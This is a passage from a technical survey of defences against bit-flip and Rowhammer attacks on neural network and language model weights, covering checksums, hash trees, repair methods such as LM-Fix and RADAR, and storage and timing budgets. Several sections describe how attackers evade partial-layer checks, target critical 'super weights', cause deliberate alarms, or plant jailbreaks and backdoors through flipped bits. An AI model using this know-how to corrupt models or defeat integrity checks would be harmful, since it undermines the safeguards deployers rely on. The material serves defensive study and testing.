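3. Restore the clean weights, or disable the altered ones until a clean copy is available.
4. Check the whole model again with the strongest check available, because one detected flip often means there are others.
5. Rerun the request from the user's original prompt.
6. Record the time, the memory address, the bits that changed and their direction, the repair, and the requests affected.

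In LM-Fix, the output test for language models, Tahmasivand and colleagues clear the processor's cache after a failed test and run the test again. If it now passes, the fault was probably in a cached copy and the weights in memory need no repair. The program should still record the failure, since a chip that fails repeatedly in this way needs replacing.

### Finding the altered part

A grouped checksum identifies the altered group, and a hash tree identifies the altered block. A test of the final output shows only that something has changed, so LM-Fix also stores a reference output for each layer and looks for layers whose outputs no longer match their references.

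In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) run the altered model and a clean copy on the same input and measure how far apart their results are after each block, one of the repeated units that make up a language model. The distance jumps at the altered block. They then hash the tensors in the affected part of that block and compare individual weights only where the hashes differ. For a 16-block model, they estimate that this takes 16.8 million comparisons instead of 1.88 billion.

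They also have a method that needs no clean copy. Each block adds its result F to its input h:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + α Fᵢ(hᵢ), normally with α = 1.

The program changes α for one block at a time, using eight values between 0.6 and 1.4, and measures the model's error on 256 exam questions. The error changes most when the program scales the damaged block, and this identified the right block in all eight single-block tests on two Llama models. However, the flips in those tests had nearly destroyed the models, so the results don't show whether the method would find a subtle change. Comparing hashes with reference digests works however small the damage is.

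### Setting flagged weights to zero

RADAR, the grouped checksum, needs no clean copy of the weights to repair a model, because it sets every weight in a failed group to zero. For example, if a group's weights are 5, −12, 30 and 7 and every input is 1, the group contributes 30 to the output. Flipping the MSB of the 5 changes this to −98, an error of 128. Zeroing the group changes it to 0, an error of 30.

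Larger groups lose more correct weights. If the inputs are independent and average zero, and a typical weight has size σ, zeroing G weights causes a smaller expected squared error than one MSB flip when

Gσ² < 128², or G < (128/σ)².

The limit is roughly 160 weights per group for weights of about 10 steps, and roughly 650 for weights of about 5 steps. Real inputs don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the formula shows why the method needs small groups and small weights.

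Interleaving also helps by spreading the loss over many outputs. In the largest layers of ResNet-18, each filter produces one output channel and has 4,608 weights. Zeroing a group of 512 neighbouring weights can remove 11% of one filter. If the group is interleaved so that its weights lie about 512 places apart, zeroing it removes only about nine weights from each of 57 filters.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy after zeroing. The clean ResNet-20 scored 90.15%, falling to 40.72% after five flips and 18.01% after ten. ResNet-18 fell from 69.79% to 5.66% and 0.18%. Zeroing the failed groups raised accuracy to:

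| Model | Group size | 5 flips | 5 flips, interleaved | 10 flips | 10 flips, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 82.66% | 85.64% | 80.86% | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 16 | 76.39% | 83.72% | 70.53% | 77.96% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 68.06% | 73.35% | 61.62% | 61.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 66.60% | 67.51% | 62.69% | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 256 | 65.12% | 66.15% | 59.95% | 64.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 62.89% | 62.87% | 57.46% | 60.69% |

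The paper's abstract gives ResNet-18's recovered accuracy after ten flips as "above 69%", but the best result in the table is 66.33%. The introduction and conclusion more correctly give it as above 60%. With the 512-weight groups that Li and colleagues recommend for ResNet-18, the share of wrong answers rises from 30% to 39%. In ResNet-20 with groups of 8, it rises from 10% to 19%.

Some of that loss may come from flips the check missed, which stay in the model because the program zeroes only the groups that fail. The published figures don't separate this damage from the loss caused by zeroing. Hashing the whole model after the first alarm would find the remaining flips, but repairing them exactly requires a clean copy or other stored data.

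To zero a group of quantized weights that use a nonzero zero point z₀, the program must write z₀, because a stored 0 would represent a nonzero weight. It should also mark the group as zeroed, because the reference value was computed from the original weights and the check may otherwise fail on every later inference. Zeroing is a poor repair for scale factors and normalization weights, because it can remove a whole channel.

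### Why zeroing is riskier in language models

A few weights in a language model can be so important that zeroing one of them ruins it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight can increase perplexity a thousandfold. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models. The last column gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%:

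| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 and 47,951 | 60.6% and 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 and 42,024 | 73.3% and 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 and 3,543 | 81.9% and 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 and infinite | 80.3% and 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 and infinite | 80.8% and 25.1% |

An accidental flip is unlikely to land in a group that contains a critical weight. A model with seven billion weights has about 13.7 million groups of 512, so a randomly chosen group has about a one in seven million chance of containing either of two critical weights. But an attacker who knows the grouping could flip the MSB of any unimportant weight that shares a group with a critical one, and the program would then destroy the model by zeroing the group.

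Exempting the largest weights from zeroing isn't reliable. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found and saw no measurable effect. This shows that size is a poor way to find critical weights, though those models may still have some. Yu and colleagues instead look for weights that cause unusually large values inside the model. When Subramanian and colleagues tried this method on OLMo-1B with 1,000 text samples, the same nine weights stood out in every sample. A deployer could keep the positions and values of such weights in less than 100 bytes of trusted storage and restore them after zeroing a group.

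A system can also disable a whole block by setting its α to 0, so that the block's input passes through unchanged. Karamat and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a set of exam questions. One flip reduced the accuracy of a three-billion-weight Llama model from 61.0% to 3.2%, and disabling the altered block raised it to 51.0%. In an eight-billion-weight model, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 3.9% and recovered to 56.0%. But they didn't test any block before block 3, and Guo and colleagues found many of the most destructive flips in Llama-3.1-8B in layers 0 and 1. Disabling a damaged expert in a mixture-of-experts model is also risky, because a very small number of experts are pivotal, according to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*.

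### Reloading from a clean copy

Reloading restores the exact weights. When Karamat and colleagues replaced the altered tensor with a clean one, accuracy returned to its original level in every case. They argue that reloading a whole language model is often impractical because storage and networks are slow. The table shows transfer times for a 14 GB model with 32 equal layers, at assumed speeds:

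| Location of the clean copy | Assumed speed | One layer (0.44 GB) | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another machine, 1 Gbit/s network | 0.125 GB/s | 3.5 s | 112 s |
| Basic solid-state drive | 0.5 GB/s | 0.9 s | 28 s |
| Fast solid-state drive | 5 GB/s | 0.09 s | 2.8 s |
| Host memory | 25 GB/s | 0.02 s | 0.6 s |

An 8 KiB block takes less than 0.1 milliseconds to transfer even over the network, so most of the delay comes from starting the read. Restarting the serving software adds to the time needed to reload the whole model.

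For small models, reloading is often fast enough to make zeroing unnecessary. ResNet-18 takes up about 11 MB, so a slow flash chip reading 10 MB/s can reload it in about 1.1 seconds, compared with the 3.3 seconds a single inference took on the processor that Li and colleagues simulated. Zeroing is more useful when a device has no local copy of the weights and its connection is slow or unreliable.

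The copy used for recovery can be damaged too. When the program rereads the model file, the operating system may return the copy in the page cache, which Rowhammer can alter, instead of the bytes on disk. The program should copy the block or tensor into the memory the model will use, hash it there, and compare the digest with the one in the verified manifest. If they differ, it should discard the cached copy and read from disk again, or use another source.

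The manifest must belong to the current version, so that an attacker can't trigger an alarm to make the system reload an old model whose signature is still valid. If the loader rearranges or quantizes the weights, the deployer should keep the clean copy in the same layout as the running model, so that the program can replace a single block without converting the original tensor again. If the attacker controls the host, as in GPUBreach, the deployer should move the service to another machine, because the attacker could interfere with every step of the reload.

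### Recomputing weights from stored outputs

LM-Fix can restore weights without a copy of them. Each output of a linear layer depends on one row of the weight matrix, so LM-Fix finds the altered rows by checking which outputs differ from their references. It then rotates the matrix by 90 degrees, which turns columns into rows, and repeats the test to find the altered columns. The altered weights lie where these rows and columns cross. If two altered weights are in different rows and columns, there are four crossings, two of which contain intact weights. LM-Fix then calculates the correct value for all four.

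Suppose two weights in a row, a and b, are suspect and the others are intact. After subtracting the contribution of the intact weights, the stored outputs for test inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) are −2 and −31. This gives

2a + b = −2 and a + 3b = −31,

so a = 5 and b = −12. A row with k suspect weights needs k independent equations. Tahmasivand and colleagues store enough outputs to recover up to 50 altered weights per layer.

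LM-Fix treats each weight's bits as an integer because rounding in floating-point arithmetic would often prevent an exact solution. In FP16, 0.05 has the same bits as the integer 10,854, and flipping the top exponent bit changes the integer to 27,238. If the test input multiplies this weight by 3, the output is 49,152 too high. Dividing by 3 gives 16,384, and subtracting this from 27,238 restores 10,854. The sums need enough bits to avoid overflow. In a row of 4,096 weights with multipliers up to 127, they can reach 34 billion, too large for a 32-bit integer.

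The stored outputs increase memory use by 1.9% to 5%. A rough calculation gives similar figures. For n test inputs, d weights per row, b_w bytes per weight and b_y bytes per stored output, the added share is

n b_y/(d b_w).

With n = 50, d = 4,096 and 16-bit weights, this is 2.4% for 4-byte outputs and 4.9% for 8-byte outputs. For a 14 GB model, the stored outputs take up roughly 270 to 700 MB, far too much for on-chip memory. They can stay in ordinary memory if the program hashes each repaired layer and compares the hash with a trusted digest. An attacker who altered the stored outputs could then prevent a repair but couldn't make the program accept a wrong one.

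Tahmasivand and colleagues report that LM-Fix recovers more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model. They don't compare it with reloading only the altered block, which would also avoid most of the transfer. LM-Fix also repaired the model after every jailbreak attack in their tests, but it doesn't correct bit flips that its output test misses.

Karamat and colleagues object that LM-Fix assumes linearity even in nonlinear layers. This isn't a problem for ordinary weight matrices, because LM-Fix solves for each matrix separately, but embedding tables and normalization weights need a different procedure.

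*MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. It stores known inputs and outputs at several points in the network, called checkpoints. To repair a layer, it calculates forwards from the checkpoint before the layer and backwards from the one after, which gives the layer's correct input and output, and then solves for the weights. This works for only one damaged layer between two checkpoints, because a second would corrupt the calculation.

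In tests that replaced all of a layer's weights with random values, MILR restored the original accuracy for every fully connected layer but couldn't repair most convolution layers. The data it stores ranges from about half the size of a backup to slightly more than a full one:

| Network | Backup of the weights | MILR's stored data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 6.68 MB | 6.81 MB |
| Small CIFAR-10 classifier | 2.79 MB | 1.51 MB |
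| Large CIFAR-10 classifier | 9.56 MB | 8.50 MB |

Ponader and colleagues point out that a backup alone can't detect errors. Adding a 32-byte digest makes detection possible, and the backup then restores every weight exactly, without rounding errors. MILR's recovery time also grows faster than the number of errors. LM-Fix makes a better case for algebraic repair because it needs much less storage, especially on devices that can't hold a second copy of the model.

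Another option is to hide an error-correcting code inside the weights. Rahaman and colleagues used one to restore a Llama model's MMLU score from 37% to its original 70% after an attack. Their method assumes that the layers carrying the code stay intact.

### When the same bit flips again

The same cells in a memory chip remain vulnerable to flipping, so restoring the correct weight to the same address repairs the model only until the attacker hammers the memory again. If a second flip occurs at an address, the program should load the clean data into different physical memory and keep the old page reserved so that no program uses it.

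How well moving the data works depends on the card. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, almost any other page is free of vulnerable cells. At GPUThor's rate on an RTX A5000, a 4 KiB page contains about 1.5 vulnerable cells on average, and fewer than a quarter of pages have none. Moving the data on such a card only delays the attacker, who would still need a cell that lines up with a damaging bit and flips in the right direction. It is better to move the model to a machine that the attacker can't share and to enable error correction if it was off.

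Zeroing can block some repeated flips. If a cell can flip only from 1 to 0, it can't change a weight stored as zero. Reloading the original weight puts the 1 back, so the cell can flip again. Most of the flips that Li and colleagues found in ResNet-18 were from 1 to 0. A cell that flips from 0 to 1 can still turn a zeroed weight into −128.

Tahmasivand and colleagues alert an administrator when flips persist, so that LM-Fix doesn't keep repairing the model forever.

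### Alarms that an attacker causes on purpose

Causing an alarm is easier than damaging a model. With a hash, any flipped bit is enough, even one with no effect on the answers. An attacker can use this to keep the service busy with repairs. If it runs for an average of U seconds between alarms and each recovery takes R seconds, the share of time it is available is

U/(U + R).

Suppose an attacker causes an alarm after every minute of service. Reloading a 14 GB model from a fast drive takes 2.8 seconds and hashing it takes another 1.8, so the service is available 93% of the time. Reloading over a 1 Gbit/s network instead lowers availability to 35%. Replacing only the altered layer from the fast drive and then hashing the whole model gives 97% availability.

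Attackers can also exploit a limit on failed checks. SILK locks a key after 64 failures to stop attackers from guessing, but an attacker who can cause failures at will can use this to lock the key. The deployer needs a way to issue a new key and move the service elsewhere. Switching off the check because it raises too many alarms would also help the attacker.

### When to stop the service

If no verified copy is available, the deployer has to either stop or use a damaged model. As alternatives to zeroing weights, Li and colleagues list halting the system, waiting for a clean copy, and letting a secondary system take over. Ponader and colleagues argue that a self-driving car may need accuracy more than constant availability, because it has redundant systems, while a website's recommendation tool can tolerate some loss of accuracy to stay available.

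A deployer can zero random and sensitive groups of weights in a clean model in advance, then measure accuracy and, for a language model, safety refusals. The results help set a limit on how many groups the program may zero before it must stop. This limit is suitable for random faults but not for deliberate attacks, because undetected flips may have planted a backdoor that ordinary tests don't trigger. After an attack, or when the cause is unclear, the program should stop until it has restored and hashed every weight.

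## Measuring detection, delay and storage

A program that stops the service after an alarm needs to detect only one flip per attack, while one that repairs the flagged weights and keeps running needs to detect nearly all of them. Researchers use "detection rate" for both the share of attacks detected and the share of flips detected, so a builder comparing schemes has to check which one each paper measured.

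### Detection per flip and per attack

The detection rate per flip is the share of flipped bits that a check catches. The detection rate per attack is the share of attacked models in which it catches at least one. If a check catches each flip independently with probability p, then for an attack with n flips

P(alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and P(every flip caught) = pⁿ.

RADAR misses about 5% of bit flips on ResNet-18. If it detects each flip independently, the chance that ten flips raise no alarm is about one in ten trillion, so the check is reliable enough to halt a service. Repair requires finding every flip, and the chance of catching all ten is only 60%, which is too low.

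In practice, missed flips aren't independent, because two flips that cancel in a checksum both go undetected. An average of half a missed flip per attack could therefore mean one missed pair in every four attacks. A tester should report how many attacks left zero, one, and two or more flips undetected, as well as the average.

Hosseini, Liu and colleagues, in *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, measured both rates. Before deployment, LIMA changes some weights by one step so that the two highest bits of each group's sum equal the two lowest. The program later adds up the group and compares the two pairs of bits, so it needs no stored reference values. In 20 PBFA runs per setting, LIMA raised an alarm in every attack, but it caught far fewer of the individual flips:

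| Network | Small groups (7–9 weights) | Medium groups (32–49) | Large groups (128–147) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 99.5% | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.2% | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Attacks on ResNet-18 with large groups averaged 12.9 flips, so reloading only the flagged groups would leave about 3.8 flips in the model.

The rate per flip also depends on when the attack stops, so two papers that end their attacks at different points will get different rates from the same check. PBFA's first few flips usually land in different groups, where LIMA catches them, and most of the misses came after accuracy had fallen below 20%.

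When one flip is enough to ruin a model, as in Llama-3.1-8B, a check that misses 5% of flips also misses 5% of attacks.

### HASHTAG's comparison with RADAR and weight encoding

Javaheripi and Koushanfar compared HASHTAG with RADAR and with the weight-encoding detector of Liu and colleagues. They ran only HASHTAG themselves and took the other figures from the original papers. The third column is added here:

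| Network | Scheme | Rate counted per | Detection | False alarms | Storage | Added run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Weight encoding | attack | 96% | 12% | 47 KB | not given |
| ResNet-20 | RADAR | flip | 97.5% | 0% | 8.2 KB | 5.27% |
| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG, 2 layers | attack | 100% | 0% | 0.5 KB | 0.01% |
| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG, 8 layers | flip | 100% | 0% | 2.1 KB | 0.03% |
| ResNet-18 | RADAR | flip | 96.2% | 0% | 5.6 KB | 1.83% |
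| ResNet-18 | HASHTAG, 7 layers | flip | 100% | 0% | 1.8 KB | 0.01% |
| ResNet-34 | Weight encoding | attack | 100% | 4% | 302 KB | not given |
| ResNet-34 | HASHTAG, 3 layers | attack | 100% | 0% | 0.8 KB | under 0.01% |
| MobileNetV2 | Weight encoding | attack | 100% | 6% | 26 KB | not given |
| MobileNetV2 | HASHTAG, 5 layers | attack | 100% | 0% | 1.3 KB | under 0.01% |

HASHTAG comes out ahead in every column, but the comparison isn't like for like.

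Javaheripi and Koushanfar tried to match RADAR's metric by hashing enough layers to catch every flip. A layer's hash shows only whether the layer has changed, so they presumably counted a flip as caught when its layer's hash changed. An alarm from RADAR on ResNet-18 narrows the change to 512 weights, while one from HASHTAG narrows it to a whole layer, which can have 2.4 million. This difference affects how much a program has to reload, but the detection column doesn't show it.

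The run times come from different machines. Li and colleagues simulated eight small Arm cores to test RADAR, while Javaheripi and Koushanfar used a real board with a larger Arm processor. Javaheripi and Koushanfar divided each check's time by the model's inference time to make the results comparable, but this makes a check's overhead look small whenever the model runs slowly. Their check of ResNet-34 takes 1.8 milliseconds, which is 0.8% of an inference on the board's GPU and 0.004% of one on its main processor, where an inference takes 40.8 seconds. Their comparison with RADAR uses the main processor.

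Javaheripi and Koushanfar conclude from these percentages that HASHTAG is 175 to 183 times as fast as RADAR. But RADAR adds 60 milliseconds to ResNet-18 and HASHTAG adds about 2, so HASHTAG is roughly 30 times as fast. HASHTAG also hashes only 7 of the 21 layers. Hashing all 21 would take an estimated 30 milliseconds, half of RADAR's time.

An attacker can easily evade a check that covers only some layers. Hosseini and colleagues tested an earlier watermark scheme that protects only one or two layers of ResNet-18, limiting the attacker to one bit flip per memory page. The attacker needed an average of 22.6 flips to ruin the unprotected model, 22.8 when avoiding one protected layer, and 23.0 when avoiding two. None of the attacks that avoided protected layers raised an alarm. HASHTAG needed to hash only two layers to catch every attack on ResNet-18, but the attackers in that test did not try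 to avoid those layers.

The false alarm rates may not measure the same thing either. Javaheripi and Koushanfar count alarms on models with no flipped bits, where a hash always matches. *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* presents a detector meant to separate attacks from harmless random flips, so its false alarms may include alarms on randomly damaged models. Karamat and colleagues describe an encoding-based detector that compares a code with the stored one and raises an alarm only if the number of differing bits exceeds a large threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, so the false alarm rate and the detection rate are hard to interpret separately.

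A fair comparison would run every scheme on the same saved set of attacked models, on the same machine. The results should give the time each scheme adds in milliseconds, the share of stored bits it covers, and separate alarm rates for clean and randomly damaged models.

### What a test without misses proves

If a check misses a share m of attacks, the chance that it catches all of n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

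m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Attacks run, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The upper bound on the miss rate is therefore nearly 14% for LIMA, with 20 runs per setting, and 5.8% for HASHTAG, with 50 runs per network. It is 0.25% for Paul and Zuzak's power measurements, which caught all 1,200 altered models. A single miss in 50 attacks would raise the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%.

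The bound applies only to further attacks of the same kind on the same model. HASHTAG's bound is too optimistic even for PBFA, because Javaheripi and Koushanfar picked the smallest number of layers that caught those same 50 attacks. A deployer should choose the settings on one set of attacks and measure the miss rate on another.

A long authentication tag misses changes too rarely for any feasible number of trials to confirm its miss rate, but a tester can shorten the check until misses become common and compare their frequency with the theory. Qi and colleagues did this for SILK, which uses 36-bit checks on each unit of weights before a final 128-bit tag. They attacked versions with 4- to 8-bit checks, and the attacks succeeded about as often as their formula predicted. They also found that an attacker who understood how SILK hides its checks in the weights could make a forgery up to 512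 times (nine bits) more likely to pass a single check. SILK therefore requires further checks before the accelerator may compute with the data.

### A storage budget for 70 billion weights

For N weights in groups of G, with t check bits per group, the storage in bytes is

Nt/(8G).

Storing two bits per 512 weights takes 34 MB for a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. The number of tensors depends on the model. The table is based on 723 tensors, with nine in each of 80 layers and three outside the layers. Storing the scale factors of the 560 large matrices as separate tensors would raise the total to 1,283.

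| Check | Size | Where it can be stored |
|---|---|---|
| 2-bit check value per 512 weights | 34 MB | trusted storage |
| 9-bit check value per 512 weights | 154 MB | trusted storage |
| 16-byte MAC tag per 8 KiB | 137 MB | DRAM, with the key on the chip |
| 8-byte MAC tag per 512 bytes | 1.1 GB | DRAM, with the key on the chip |
| SHA-256 hash tree over 8 KiB blocks | 547 MB | DRAM, with the 32-byte root in trusted storage |
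| SHA-256 digest per tensor | 23 to 41 KB | trusted storage |
| 8-bit Pearson hash per tensor, one shared table | 1 to 1.5 KB | trusted storage |

NVIDIA's H100 has 50 MB of second-level cache, the A100 has 40 MB and the RTX A6000 has 6 MB. RADAR's check values would take up about two thirds of the H100's cache and wouldn't fit in the A6000's. A program also can't treat ordinary cache as trusted storage, because the hardware writes cached data back to DRAM to free space. Designers set aside much less memory for security. The SILK design, for example, reserves 44 KiB for its records of changing data such as the KV cache. That is enough space for a digest of every tensor but not for a check value for every 512 weights.

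A deployer can keep a large table of check values in DRAM and put only its 32-byte digest in trusted storage. The program hashes the table before using it, which means reading another 34 MB in a pass over 70 GB. This detects changes to the table but doesn't stop an attacker from reading it, so it isn't enough for a checksum whose reference values must stay secret.

Splitting the model over several accelerators also reduces the storage on each. With four devices, each needs about 8.5 MB for two-bit check values.

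### A time budget for the same model

Assume that the whole model fits on one accelerator that reads 3,350 GB/s from its memory, about the rated speed of an H100. Reading all the weights takes

70/3,350 s ≈ 21 ms.

A separate pass to check the weights reads all of them, as does each step of text generation, which produces one token for every request in the batch. The check therefore takes about as long as one generation step, provided that hashing is at least as fast as reading from memory.

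If D is the time for a pass, s the time for a generation step and k the number of steps between checks, the check slows generation by D/(ks). With b requests in the batch, it adds D/(bk) to the time per token. The table assumes that a step takes 21 milliseconds at either batch size and that generation stops during the check:

| Check frequency | Slowdown | Added per token, one request | Added per token, 32 requests |
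|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100% | 21 ms | 0.65 ms |
| Every 100 steps | 1% | 0.21 ms | 0.0065 ms |
| Every 60 seconds | 0.035% | 0.007 ms | 0.0002 ms |

A larger batch spreads the checking time over more tokens, but the percentage slowdown stays the same as long as reading the weights determines how long each step takes. In very large batches, arithmetic and KV cache reads lengthen each step, so the percentage slowdown falls. With 60-millisecond steps, even checking at every step would slow generation by 35% instead of 100%.

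Checking the weights after every answer can undo the benefit of batching. A 500-token answer takes 500 steps, so one check that takes as long as a step adds 0.2% to the running time. If 32 requests in a batch finish at different times and each triggers its own check, the overhead rises to 6.4%. The server can avoid this by holding finished answers briefly and releasing several after one check.

A running checksum avoids the extra pass over the weights by using weights that the accelerator has already fetched. The model does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each request, so one more addition per weight increases the arithmetic for a batch of b requests by 1/(2b), which is 50% for one request and 1.6% for 32. The slowdown may be larger, because an accelerator's matrix circuits do the model's arithmetic much faster than its general circuits could do the extra additions.

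### When hashing can't keep up with memory

Hashing is usually much slower than reading. The lower estimate for SHA-256 from Gan and Ghodsi's tests on an A100 is 17 GB/s. At that speed, hashing 70 GB would take 4.1 seconds, about the time needed to generate 200 tokens. A check every 60 seconds would slow generation by about 7%.

Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *ModelShield*, measured how much the choice of hash matters. ModelShield hashes every layer on the GPU after each inference and releases the result only if the hashes match. The tests used 8-bit classifiers, one image at a time, on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti:

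| Network | Inference | SHA-256 | xxHash | xxHash with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.10 ms | 28.72 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.51 ms | 74.29 ms | 12.52 ms | 0.19 ms |
| VGG-11 | 21.03 ms | 164.20 ms | 22.12 ms | 0.37 ms |

With SHA-256, checking VGG-11 took nearly eight times as long as running it. The fastest version added between 0.1% and 1.8% to the running time. The paper gives the increase for MobileNetV2 as 0.10%, but an increase of 0.19 milliseconds out of 19.51 is about 1%.

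ModelShield's hash tree has only two levels. If the program divides a layer's n blocks into c chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel and then combines the c results, the number of consecutive steps is

(n/c − 1) + (c − 1),

which is smallest when c = √n. The largest layer of VGG-11 has 2,359,296 weights, or 36,864 blocks of 64 bytes. With 192 chunks, the number of steps falls from 36,863 to 382, a factor of 96. The measured time fell by a factor of 60.

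xxHash isn't cryptographic, and ModelShield keeps the reference hashes in ordinary memory. Guo and colleagues rely on Rowhammer being too imprecise to rewrite a stored hash, so the fast figures in the table don't apply to a system that must resist an attacker with write access.

Dedicated circuits can also fail to keep up with memory. In Qi and colleagues' simulations, a design with an 8-byte tag for every 256 bytes added 3.6% to the time for reading the weights when memory delivered 8 bytes per cycle. At 16 bytes per cycle it added 14.9%, probably because the tag circuit had become the bottleneck. Even the faster setting is only 9.6 GB/s at the chip's 600 MHz, so these percentages may not apply to an accelerator with 350 times that bandwidth.

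### A test plan

1. Flip random bits. Test single flips in every bit position and every kind of tensor, then pairs within one group, then bursts that damage a whole memory row. Rahaman and colleagues flip up to 25% of the bits in the layers that their code protects, which is a hard test for a code that repairs errors but an easy one for a check that only has to notice them. They also leave the embedding and output matrices of language models out of both the protection and the injected errors. A deployer should include them, and should run about 3,000 trials per kind of error to bring the upper bound on the miss rate down to 0.1%.

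2. Run standard attacks. For image classifiers, use PBFA and its targeted version, T-BFA, which makes the model confuse one class with another. For language models, Rahaman and colleagues use AttentionBreaker and SilentStriker, which lowered the exam score of an eight-billion-weight Llama model from 70% to 37%. Stop each attack after one, two, five and ten flips, and record detection both per flip and per attack.

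3. Give the attacker the algorithm. Let the search avoid the checked layers and bits, and let it add flips that cancel in the check. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with attackers who knew LIMA's exact groups. With at most one flip per memory page, none of them could reduce ResNet-18 to guessing. With two flips per page and large groups, they did so without an alarm, using about 105 flips in one variant and 252 in another, compared with 14 for an unprotected model. The limit of one flip per page comes from an attack on DDR3 memory, so a tester should set it according to the memory in use.

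4. Look for false alarms on clean models. Run the check for weeks across restarts, software updates and all the batch sizes used in service. A check that runs once a minute for 30 days without an alarm has passed 43,200 times, but the 95% bound still allows a false alarm about every ten days.

5. Measure the delay under load. Flip bits at random moments while the server is at its busiest, and record the time until the alarm and the number of answers that users received in between. Report the longest delay as well as the average, and repeat the test with the checking program paused, to see whether anything notices that a check is late. Then compare the server's throughput with the check on and off at the same batch sizes.

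## What verified weights do and do not guarantee

A passed check supports one statement:

At time t, the bytes in list B matched those party P approved, except with probability ε, provided the components in set C worked correctly.

Anyone reporting the result has to give a value for each of the five letters. If one is missing, readers tend to assume the most generous value, such as every byte in the machine for B or every moment since loading for t.

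### Which bytes

List B often contains only the large weight matrices. But a quantized weight also depends on its scale factor and zero point, so it can be wrong even when the stored integer is intact. If a group of weights shares an FP16 scale of 0.01, flipping the scale's top exponent bit multiplies every weight in the group by 65,536, while a SHA-256 digest of the integers still matches. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a way to make language models less sensitive to bit flips, cites an attack called Flip-S that targets scale factors for this reason. Similarly, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit zero point shifts every weight that uses it by 128 steps.

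Some compressed formats store a short seed and reconstruct many weights from it, which can spread one flip even further. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) counted how many weights one flip changed in a single matrix of Llama-3-8B. The last two results come from simulated propagation:

| Format | Weights changed by one flip |
|---|---|
| Unquantized | 1 |
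| SeedLM | 8 |
| AWQ | 70 |
| S-Quant | 7.31 million (43.56%) |
| Seed-Q | 16.77 million (99.99%) |

Biases matter because the model adds each one to every output of its channel. In an 8-bit model, a bias is usually a 32-bit integer, and flipping its bit k changes its value by s · 2ᵏ, where s is the bias's scale. A flip in a high bit can push the whole channel to its limit on every input. In six image and speech networks, Abumandour and colleagues compared a flip in the median bias tensor with one in the median 8-bit tensor. The expected squared change in the model's raw output scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the bias flip.

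Defences often leave out biases and normalization weights. Abumandour and colleagues cite one defence that omits biases because its designers assumed they were too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely, and an error-correcting scheme that skips the 32-bit biases. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that most published attacks target only weights, but it includes biases in its own analysis. *Rotated Robustness* doesn't protect normalization weights because its method of mixing channels would change what the normalization layer computes.

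The share of parameter bits that a check covers can be misleading. In the four language models that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the quantized weights hold more than 99.96% of the parameter bits, so a deployer could check all of those bits and still miss every normalization weight.

Adapters need checking too. If a program keeps a low-rank adapter separate, it computes with W + BA, where W is the original matrix. Adding δ to the entry in row i and column j of B adds δ times row j of A to row i of the sum. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, one altered number can therefore change 4,096 effective weights while the digest of W still matches. To avoid such omissions, a deployer can start with a list of everything the running model reads from memory, check every item on it by default, and give a reason for each item they remove.

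### At what time

A checking program reads blocks of weights one after another. If a pass runs from 14:00:00 to 14:00:05, a match shows that each block was intact when the program read it. It doesn't show that the whole model was intact at any one moment, because an attacker with write access could alter the first block just after the program reads it and restore the last block just before its turn. Any claim based on the pass should therefore give both times. The claim doesn't cover any time after the pass, because a block can change between the check and its next use.

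Checking more often narrows this gap but can slow inference considerably. *Rotated Robustness* timed its own GPU version of RADAR's checksum, which recomputed the check values before each matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA H200. With eight requests at a time, the check added less than 5% to the time to process a prompt, but it added 123% to the time to generate a token with Qwen2.5-7B and 131% with a larger Mistral model.

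A claim that weights are verified also has to name the copy that the program checked, since a match on one machine gives no information about the copy on another. Even on one GPU, the program may read an intact copy of a small tensor from the cache while the copy in DRAM is wrong.

### With what probability

The probability ε is the chance that altered bytes pass the check. The chance that bytes which passed are altered also depends on how often alterations happen. Suppose an 8-bit hash misses 1 in 256 alterations. If a fault alters the weights before one check in 1,000, about one pass in 256,000 accepts altered weights. If an attacker alters them before every second check, that rises to one pass in 257.

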